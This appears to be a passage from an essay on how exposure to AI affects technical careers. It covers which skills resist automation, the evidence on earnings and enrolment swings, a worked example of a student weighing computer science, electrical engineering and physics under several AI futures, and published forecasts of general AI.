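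Scientific jobs don't necessarily have low exposure, even though the coefficient for science is negative, because jobs that need more science usually need more reading and writing too. If the importance of reading, writing, critical thinking and science each rises by 0.1, the predicted β rises by 0.05. Among jobs with equal amounts of reading and writing, those that need more science probably involve more time at a laboratory bench or with patients, and the raters gave hands-on work a zero. The coefficient may therefore reflect physical work more than the difficulty of scientific reasoning.

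Jobs that need more mathematics were rated less exposed to a chat window alone (α, coefficient −0.127) but more exposed once extra software counted for half (β, 0.161). Because β is halfway between α and γ, which counts the software in full, the coefficient for γ must be 2 × 0.161 + 0.127 = 0.45. (The preprint has a different figure, apparently because part of that column is shifted by a row.) The raters presumably thought that the chatbots of 2023 calculated badly and that connecting them to proper software would fix this. If so, the protection came from a weakness of early chatbots, and it has gone now that AI gets nearly perfect scores on very hard mathematics problems.

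Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have also weakened the case that critical thinking is hard to automate. The 2023 raters had to imagine a model that couldn't reliably follow an argument through many steps. In 2026 the science writer Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old subfield called a "nine-loop amplitude", a very precise prediction of how particles scatter in a simplified theory. He chose a problem that needed a huge amount of computation because he thought he could judge its difficulty better than the difficulty of finding a new idea. Claude did the calculation about a month later, according to his guest post for Anthropic, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026).

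The result for critical thinking therefore probably no longer holds, at least for reasoning that someone can do on paper. The result for science may still hold where the work involves equipment. Repeating the regression with Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 ratings would be a simple way to check both.

### Hands-on work

Scientists' use of AI supports the idea that physical work is harder to automate. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data analysis made up 34 percent of use in the chat service and 48 percent in Claude Code. Researchers hardly used Claude for the 20 percent of tasks on which a language model rated AI least capable, which included most physical tasks.

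Bench work can also be a bottleneck. If it takes 40 percent of an experimentalist's time and AI does the rest instantly, the experimentalist can finish at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many projects.

Working on a site or in a laboratory doesn't protect a job by itself, though. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared AI exposure with 21 O*NET ratings of working conditions, such as hazards, outdoor work and repetitive movements, in 754 US occupations. More exposed occupations had fewer of these conditions, but the link was much weaker among occupations with similar physical demands, preparation and wages. When Yu measured exposure to language models, the remaining link was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the link remained when Yu used the ability scores of Felten and colleagues. This suggests that engineers on a building site have low exposure because they do physical tasks,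 that the site's conditions add little, and that an engineer who spends the day at a computer in the site office has about the same exposure as one in a city office.

The protection also depends on the state of robotics, which measures of exposure to language models don't cover. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Stanford data scientist James Zou as saying that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments. They can also be prohibitively expensive. Both limits could ease during a graduate's career.

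### Specifying the problem and its constraints

Defining a problem includes settling its constraints. If a client asks for a "quiet" pump, someone has to find out how quiet, at what distance and at what price.

AI can solve a problem correctly even when the answer isn't useful. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found connections between these calculations and ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Claude-shaped science* that the connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about. However, Schwartz also made progress by letting Claude look for problems that suited it, so AI already does some of the work of choosing problems.

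Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar division of labour in more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists often asked AI what to investigate when exploring possible directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. This shows how scientists prefer to work, which may differ from what AI could do.

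As AI makes reasoning more abundant, choosing which problem to work on matters more. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that even automated research requires choosing which simulation or model request to run next, based on plausibility, cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. This describes the skill well, but it doesn't show that the skill requires a person, since AI can also estimate costs and probabilities and will probably get better at it.

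Economists who study AI in science often leave a role for human judgement. In *AI in Science*, for example, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a tool that helps people search through combinations of ideas. They describe its help with design as strong and its help with asking questions as subtler. But they chose to model AI as augmentation, so their model can't rule out full automation.

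Yu found that occupations where workers have little freedom to decide their tasks and priorities tended to be less exposed to language models, so the exposure indices don't support the idea that judgement protects a job either. This may be because jobs with a lot of discretion are mostly office jobs. The safer part of specifying a problem is probably finding out things that only the client or night-shift workers know, which takes access to people as well as good judgement.

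### Testing and checking results

When ideas and designs become easy to produce, people who can find out which ones work should become more valuable. The best evidence for this is a survey of 637 US and UK scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall reports that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years.

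Checking AI's output takes up some of the time that AI saves. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter.

The survey is better evidence that delays have moved to a different stage of research than that hiring has risen. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the scientists estimated their own savings. Backlogs grew for fewer than half of them. A longer backlog also doesn't necessarily create jobs, because a laboratory with 50 untested ideas and money for ten experiments a year needs only enough people for ten. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments remain slow and expensive, and that scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without a good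 reason to expect a result.

The value of being able to check AI output also depends on the field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that theoretical subjects will speed up first, because computers can check formal proofs. In other fields, it says, people with practical laboratory knowledge can help in the short term by discarding unpromising proposals before anyone pays to test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science policy, and Imperial College London's *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* points out that experiments, trials and peer review can't easily grow as fast as the number of ideas.

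Some tests can't go faster however good AI becomes. Engineers usually measure the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, because it needs that long to harden enough. But this wait doesn't determine whether a person or a machine does the test. Reading through AI's answers is probably the weakest form of testing to learn. Designing tests that would expose mistakes and taking reliable measurements should stay useful for longer.

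### Responsibility backed by a licence

A licensed engineer stamps drawings or reports with a professional engineer's seal to take responsibility for them. US states generally require the engineer to have prepared the work or closely supervised it. An AI system can't hold a licence, so where the law requires a seal, the firm needs a licensed engineer even if AI did all the calculations.

In their 2023 ratings of job exposure to language models, Eloundou and colleagues found that human raters and GPT-4 tended to get "stuck" on tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight or judgement. A rater can reasonably label such a task exposed because AI could do it, or unexposed because AI may not be allowed to.

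A licensing requirement protects the person who signs off the work much more than the people who prepare it. Suppose a design takes juniors 100 hours to draft and a licensed engineer 20 hours to review, and everyone works 1,600 hours a year. A firm that produces 80 designs a year needs five juniors and one licensed engineer. If AI does the drafting, the firm still needs the licensed engineer, but perhaps none of the juniors. If better software then halves the review time, one licensed engineer can review 160 designs a year.

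Legal liability alone protects jobs less than a legal requirement for a licensed professional's seal. The seal is required whatever AI's error rate, while a firm that is only liable for mistakes can weigh their cost against the cost of checking. If an error costs $1 million, AI makes one in 1 percent of designs, and a human check catches nine in ten of them, the check is worth $9,000 per design. If AI's error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the check is worth only $900, and the firm may prefer to buy insurance.

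The argument that licensing protects technical jobs from automation is based on how licensing works, and little employment data supports it so far. Many technical jobs also don't need a licence, and a legislature can change the rules. But engineers and the public both have reasons to oppose removing a safety requirement, so the protection should outlast most purely technical limits on AI.

### Work with clients and teams

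Conversational skill alone is poor protection against automation. The 2023 raters were told to treat tasks with a high degree of human interaction as unexposed, yet in the regression, jobs that depend on listening were more exposed than otherwise similar jobs. Jobs that depend on speaking were also more exposed when the measure counted extra software. Customer service, which consists largely of talking to people, is one of the most exposed occupations by recorded AI use.

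Raters also had trouble rating meetings and negotiations. AI might help with these tasks, but only if several people changed their habits at once. That could take years in a firm with long-standing clients, and much less time in a new one. A chatbot lacks the trust that an engineer earns from a client over three projects, but new graduates don't have that trust yet either.

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) cites Deming's earlier finding that demand for jobs that rely heavily on social skills has risen since 1980. That finding covers the decades before chatbots, however, and the main tests of AI on real work leave out talking to clients and working in teams, so there is little direct evidence of how well AI would do at either.

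### Mathematical and physical foundations

Being able to calculate now offers little protection against automation. The stronger reason to learn foundations, such as structural mechanics, is to recognise bad work. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked AI to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. This may be because experts find more to question, or because harder requests produce worse answers.

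Foundations such as calculus and mechanics may also go out of date more slowly than particular tools. Deming and Noray compared the skills listed in US online job advertisements in 2007 and 2019. By 2019, 47 percent of computing and mathematical advertisements asked for at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007, compared with 29 percent of all advertisements. About a third of the overall change came from particular software. Demand for Python and the building-design program Revit grew, while Adobe Flash and Solaris became obsolete. Calculus and mechanics don't become obsolete in the same way, but advertisements for graduates seldom list them, so the data don't measure how much employers value them.

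### How fast technical knowledge loses value

Deming and Noray argued that this turnover of skills erodes the advantage of applied technical degrees. In their model, a worker's pay in year t of a career is

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t−1)

where w is the career's pay rate, H is what the worker learned at university, a is what the worker learns each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose H is 10 and a is 1. By year 11, pay has risen 63 percent if Δ is 2 percent, but only 20 percent if Δ is 5 percent.

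In Deming and Noray's survey data, the earnings advantage of computer science and engineering graduates over graduates in a broad group of other subjects seemed to shrink with age, from about 45 percent early in their careers to 33 percent by age 50. In an earlier draft, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), Deming and Noray estimated that the return to applied technical degrees fell by more than half within ten years.

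The data come from the American Community Survey for 2009 to 2017, which records each person once, so like the New York Fed's pay figures, they compare different people at different ages. If the older graduates had earned 33 percent more throughout their careers and the younger ones were to earn 45 percent more throughout theirs, the survey would show the advantage shrinking with age, even though each graduate's advantage stayed the same.

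*College Majors and Earnings Growth*, a February 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Choi, Kinsler and colleagues, avoided this problem by following the same people over time. It linked survey respondents to employers' earnings records from 27 states and found that the earnings of engineering and computer science graduates grew at least as fast as those of other graduates.

In a 2025 draft, Choi and colleagues trace the difference to how workers' earnings are compared. They first reproduced the earlier result, in which technical graduates' earnings fell by about 15 percent relative to the comparison group between ages 23 and 50. When they used all of the same people's years of earnings, 18 on average, instead of one year each, the fall shrank to about 3 percent, which could easily be chance. It disappeared when they compared each worker only with his or her own earlier earnings.

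The most likely explanation is that recent technical graduates, especially those born after 1980, started with a larger advantage than earlier ones. This may be partly because stronger students chose these subjects. Between 1992 and 2019, the share of graduates at the 100 most selective universities who took engineering or computer science rose from 12.6 to 20.2 percent.

The longer records are more convincing on earnings because they follow actual careers. They don't contradict the evidence that skills change quickly, which Choi and colleagues accept. Technical workers apparently learned new skills fast enough to keep their advantage. Deming and Noray note that demand for Flash skills collapsed when Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash, but Flash programmers quickly learned something else, so their wages didn't suffer.

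Physics also looks good on this measure, but the evidence is less specific. Choi and colleagues found that the earnings of life and physical science graduates grew faster than those of engineers and computer scientists, even after they allowed for further degrees. That group combines physics with biology, though, and some of these graduates presumably became doctors.

Both studies use data from before ChatGPT's release and cover people who had jobs where they could learn. If AI makes tasks change faster, the ability to learn new skills will matter more, but graduates who can't get a first technical job will find it harder to keep up.

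### Lasting and present limits

A limit on AI is lasting if a much more capable system would still face it. The table applies this test to the skills above.

| Skill | Main reason it still needs a person | What would remove that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work with equipment and on sites | Robots are expensive and cope badly with unfamiliar places | Cheaper and better robots |
| Specifying a problem | AI often misses context; clients decide what they want | Better AI and records for the first; nothing technical for the second |
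| Testing results | Many tests need equipment or expert judgement | Automated laboratories, better simulations |
| Sealing a design | The law requires a licensed person | A change in the law |
| Work with clients and teams | Trust and habit | Clients and colleagues who prefer to deal with AI |
| Calculation | Almost none | Already largely gone |

The only limits on automation that are clearly lasting are the licence and the client's right to decide. That right protects the client more than the engineer, since a client could explain the decision directly to an AI system. Trust is harder to classify because it depends on people's preferences, which may change slowly or not at all. The other limits exist now but may not last, although robots may take decades to become cheap enough for most sites.

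A present limit on automation can be worth more to a new graduate than a lasting one. A 22-year-old can inspect a site or run a test in the first week of a job, but can't seal a design until years later. In civil engineering, inspections and tests can count towards the licence needed to seal designs. A programmer who learns to test software well has no similar legal protection to work towards, and depends on staying better than AI at deciding what to test.

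## Choosing a degree when the scores may be out of date

A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will look for work in 2031, eight years after raters produced the scores behind many rankings of degrees. By then, both AI and the number of graduates competing for the same jobs will have changed. The scores can still help a student ask the right questions about particular jobs, but the degree should also be a good choice if AI advances faster or slower than expected.

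### Five checks

A student or adviser can work through these steps for each degree on the shortlist.

1. List the jobs that graduates of the particular programme take. The department or careers office may have the figures. National figures are a second choice.
2. Look up each common job in at least one capability-based index, one usage-based index and the BLS categories. Write down the highest and lowest results and the date of the ratings, since an average hides disagreement.
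3. Check whether employers are hiring beginners. Count the advertisements that ask for no more than a year's experience, and ask employers at a careers fair how many graduates they took this year and two years ago.
4. Cross out the tasks that AI can already do and see what is left. It has to be work that somebody would pay for and that a new graduate could do.
5. Compare pay, the cost of the degree, the chance of finishing it, and how easily its graduates change field.

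Suppose a student called Hanna has offers from one university to study computer science, electrical engineering or physics. The table shows what she finds. All the entries are invented, and the physics column leaves out graduates who go on to a doctorate.

| | Computer science | Electrical engineering | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs | Nearly all in software and data | 60% testing, power and equipment; 40% design and software | 20% laboratories and instruments; 80% software, data and finance |
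| Exposure | High in most indices | Indices disagree | Low for laboratory jobs, high for the rest |
| Hiring of beginners | Well down | Steady | Down, except in laboratories |
| Work left after crossing out | Deciding what to build, checking results | Testing and starting up equipment | Building and repairing instruments |
| Hanna's chance of finishing | 90% | 75% | 85% |

Hanna can't conclude much about electrical engineering from the indices. She can learn more by crossing out each job's exposed tasks and checking whether a new graduate would get to do the rest. A new electrical engineer can start testing equipment in the first month, while a new developer rarely gets to decide what to build.

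Physics looks like the best degree for changing fields later. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* gives the example of physicists who couldn't find suitable jobs in physics and went into finance. This flexibility helps in a slump that affects only physics, but much less if AI automates computer-based work in general, because finance and software would then shrink at the same time.

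### Students react to past markets

Hanna's table describes today's job market, and most students have little else to go on. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) models the booms and busts that can result when students rely on current conditions. *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (National Academy of Engineering, 2018) explains the model using the founding of NASA in 1958, which suddenly raised demand for engineers. Universities couldn't supply more of them for about four years, so pay rose sharply and employers complained of a shortage. The high pay attracted students. When they graduated, pay fell, people began to talk of a glut, and enrolment dropped, leading to the next shortage.

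The following numbers are invented. Suppose that after demand rises, pay in thousands of dollars is 140 minus the number of engineers in thousands. The number of engineers four years later, in the same units, is 20 plus half of today's pay.

| Time | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise in demand | 50,000 | $60,000 |
| Just after it | 50,000 | $90,000 |
| 4 years later | 65,000 | $75,000 |
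| 8 years later | 57,500 | $82,500 |
| 12 years later | 61,250 | $78,750 |

Students who enrol when engineers earn $90,000 will earn $75,000 when they graduate. Those who enrol when pay has fallen to $75,000 will earn $82,500. If every student had foreseen how the others would respond, the number of engineers would have gone straight to 60,000 and pay to $80,000, with no cycle.

Real students fall somewhere in between. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering enrolment is remarkably sensitive to career prospects, but that a model in which students partly look ahead fits the US data reasonably well. An earlier version of their work, summarised by the National Academies, found that fewer freshmen entered engineering when many students were already enrolled, other things being equal. This makes the swings smaller than in the pure cobweb model. But changes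 of direction are much harder to forecast than long trends, and often become visible in the data only years later.

Petroleum engineering had an especially sharp cycle. Enrolment reached a record just as oil prices began to fall in 2014. Students who graduated in 2017 or later faced a job market nothing like the one they had seen when they chose their major, according to JPT, an oil industry trade magazine. JPT's *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* reports that undergraduate enrolment then fell from 8,712 to 6,263 in a single year.

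### Computing enrolment in 2026

Computing seems to be in the second half of such a cycle. Enrolment in four-year computer science programmes rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences fell 8.4 percent at four-year institutions and 11.2 percent at two-year ones from spring 2025 to spring 2026.

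The decline sped up in the autumn. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports declines of 12.4 percent at four-year institutions, 12.3 percent at two-year institutions and 10.4 percent among graduate students. These figures may change before the final count, due in January, because only about 46 percent of institutions had reported (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026). If the 12.4 percent decline applied to the 206,442 students enrolled in 2025, about 181,000 would remain, still a fifth more than in 2018.

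Gioino notes that hiring began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, but enrolment didn't visibly fall until about three years later. Goldman Sachs economists, in a note quoted by Lichtenberg, think students may still be adjusting faster than in the past, when it usually took a few years, because AI is so prominent in the news.

So far, students have moved away from computing more than from AI-exposed degrees in general. Goldman Sachs found that enrolment in computer science and computer programming each fell by more than 10 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, while enrolment in healthcare and engineering grew by about 3 percent on average. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who count engineering as highly exposed, found that total enrolment in the most exposed degrees was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017. Light compared fields whose exposure differed by roughly the gap between the skilled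 trades and computer science. Enrolment in the more exposed field fell by only about 1.5 percent relative to the less exposed one between 2022–23 and 2025–26.

Surveys suggest a stronger reaction, but they are hard to interpret. In a poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 42 percent of bachelor's students said AI had made them reconsider their degree, and 16 percent said they had already changed field. Eckhardt and Goldschlag point out that the pollsters didn't ask whether students were moving away from AI or towards it. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found that generative AI had hardly any influence on whether high school students chose to study computing, though that was before the steepest falls in enrolment.

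Some students are learning computing without majoring in it. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that Northwestern University has fewer new computer science majors, but so many students from other departments are taking computer science courses that it is trying to hire three more professors. For Hanna, electrical engineering with several programming courses might be a better hedge than either subject alone.

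### When smaller classes help

Fewer students should mean less competition for those who stay, as eventually happened in petroleum engineering. According to JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs*, the number of graduates fell from 2,615 in 2017 to an expected 660 in 2024, by which time most final-year students had jobs lined up well before graduation and some had several offers.

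But demand for petroleum engineers had recovered as well. A couple of years earlier, when classes were already small, paid internships were so scarce that the University of Oklahoma created a summer programme to replace them. JPT's *Fewer Grads + More Jobs* had suggested in its title in 2018 that job hunters needed both smaller classes and more demand.

Smaller classes improve a graduate's chances of finding a job only if enrolment falls faster than hiring. Suppose 100 computing graduates compete for 80 entry-level jobs. If the class shrinks to 75 and the number of jobs stays the same, there is a job for everyone. But if the number of jobs falls to 40 over the same period, only 53 percent of the smaller class can get one, down from 80 percent.

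Three other things could weaken the benefit for computing graduates. New graduates will compete with people from earlier classes who are still looking for a software job. Firms can also recruit abroad, which the National Academy of Engineering says can change the number of engineers within about a year and makes swings in pay smaller. And a software firm that can't find enough graduates may use more AI instead. In a normal cobweb, a shortage lasts until students finish training, but AI could fill part of the gap immediately.

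The head of Neumont University, a college that specialised in computer science, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually create a shortage of graduates. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he could be right. Most of the relief for job seekers would come late, because students who enrolled near the 2024 peak will still be graduating in 2028. Someone who starts in 2027 will probably graduate with a smaller class. MarketWatch reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below.

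### Three futures for one student

Nobody can tell Hanna what AI will do by 2031, but she can check how her choice depends on it. She considers three possible futures:

- Slow adoption: AI speeds up technical work, but firms still hire graduates for most of it.
- Screen work largely automated: AI does most technical work that needs only a computer, while robots remain expensive.
- Physical work automated too: robots can also do most site and laboratory work at a competitive cost.

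The payoff is her average yearly income over the first five years after graduation, including any time out of work. The table gives it in thousands of dollars, assuming she finishes the degree.

| Future | Computer science | Electrical engineering | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 95 | 85 | 75 |
| Screen work largely automated | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Physical work automated too | 30 | 30 | 30 |

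The amounts are guesses. The ones for slow adoption are ranked by recent starting pay. For the middle row, Hanna assumes that graduates in hands-on jobs would earn $90,000 and that the rest would earn $40,000 on average. In her table, 60 percent of electrical engineers go into hands-on jobs, so their payoff is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. Only 20 percent of physics graduates do, so theirs is 50. In the last row, she has no reason to favour any degree, so she gives all three the same amount.

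Multiplying each payoff by the probability of its future and adding up the results gives an expected income for each degree.

| Hanna's beliefs | Slow / screen / physical too | Computer science | Electrical engineering | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 80% / 15% / 5% | 83.5 | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| Middling | 50% / 40% / 10% | 66.5 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Fast software, slow robots | 20% / 75% / 5% | 50.5 | 71.0 | 54.0 |
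| Fast everywhere | 5% / 15% / 80% | 34.8 | 38.8 | 35.3 |

Computer science is the best choice for Hanna if she thinks slow AI adoption is more than three times as likely as AI automating screen work. Otherwise, electrical engineering is best. Computer science earns $10,000 more than electrical engineering under slow adoption and $30,000 less if AI automates screen work. If smaller classes raised computer science earnings under slow adoption to $105,000, slow adoption would only have to be more than one and a half times as likely for computer science to be the best choice.

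The $30,000 assumes that electrical engineers get hands-on jobs, and under middling beliefs the result depends on that assumption. If only 25 percent of them got such jobs instead of 60 percent, the two degrees would be equal at $66,500. The degrees would also be nearly equal if 60 percent still got them but so many displaced office workers applied that pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000. Hanna therefore has more to gain from finding out where this university's electrical engineers work, and whether she could get one of the hands-on jobs, than from refining her estimate of when AI will automate programming.

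In this example, physics never ranks first because so few of its graduates work with equipment. If two thirds did, physics would narrowly beat electrical engineering in the scenario where software advances quickly and robots advance slowly. A student who wants to build instruments and chooses a physics department that teaches this could reasonably rank physics higher.

The chance of finishing matters too. Suppose Hanna would earn $45,000 on average if she left without a degree. Under middling beliefs, her 90 percent chance of finishing computer science gives an expected income of about $64,400 (0.9 × $66,500 + 0.1 × $45,000), while her 75 percent chance of finishing electrical engineering gives about $66,400. This removes most of electrical engineering's advantage. If her chance of finishing it were below about 68 percent, computer science would be the better choice.

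She could also put off part of the decision. Mathematics, physics and programming are useful for all three degrees, so she could choose a university that lets her switch after a year or two, when she has seen more of how hiring and AI are developing. If she could learn for certain which future was coming before she had to commit, her expected income under middling beliefs would rise from $73,500 to $78,500. The real benefit would be smaller, because turning points are hard to recognise and some courses would not count towards the new degree.

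### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, differ by decades. At the early end, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up AI research. The *State of AI Report*, published by the investor Nathan Benaich in October 2026, also predicts AGI in 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so it will be hard to tell whether the prediction came true.

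A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) is much more cautious. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median forecast is that AGI will exist by 2050. Lee says the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms top experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That is close to Hanna's future in which AI automates screen work, and it doesn't require robots.

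80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* explains that AGI forecasts tend to be later when the definition includes physical abilities, because robotics lags behind. Under one such definition, superforecasters in 2022 gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2048, but that was before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates.

There is some reason to lean towards faster forecasts than the panel's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated it, and AI researchers had somewhat underestimated it. Todd's own forecast for the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2026 was 32 percent, higher than most, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic,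 as the advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

But the same forecasters have so far been mostly right to expect little effect on employment and economic output. Hanna's payoffs depend on how firms use AI, so the sceptical row of her table fits someone who expects slow adoption even if AI advances quickly. The middling row seems more reasonable for a student who will start a career in the early 2030s, but the evidence doesn't rule out either row.

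### Why very fast progress makes the ranking matter less

If AI automates both screen work and physical work, Hanna's income will depend more on savings, taxes and government policy than on her major. Every degree has the same payoff in that future, so making that future more likely shrinks the differences between degrees but doesn't change which one is best, provided the other two futures remain equally likely. With an 80 percent chance of it, electrical engineering beats computer science by only $4,000 a year. If Hanna much preferred computer science, four years of studying it would be worth that loss of income.

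Fast progress in software alone has the opposite effect. If AI automates screen work while robots remain expensive, the gap between the two degrees is over $20,000 a year. AI that can do most engineering design could also help build cheaper robots, so how long the gap would last is very uncertain. If robots caught up two years after Hanna graduated, the extra $30,000 a year from electrical engineering would total only $60,000.

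A cheaper programme would leave Hanna better off whichever forecast turns out to be right, as long as it gave her the same training and the same chance of finishing. MarketWatch interviewed a 2026 computer science graduate who works as a fast-food cashier while trying to pay off $96,000 in student debt.
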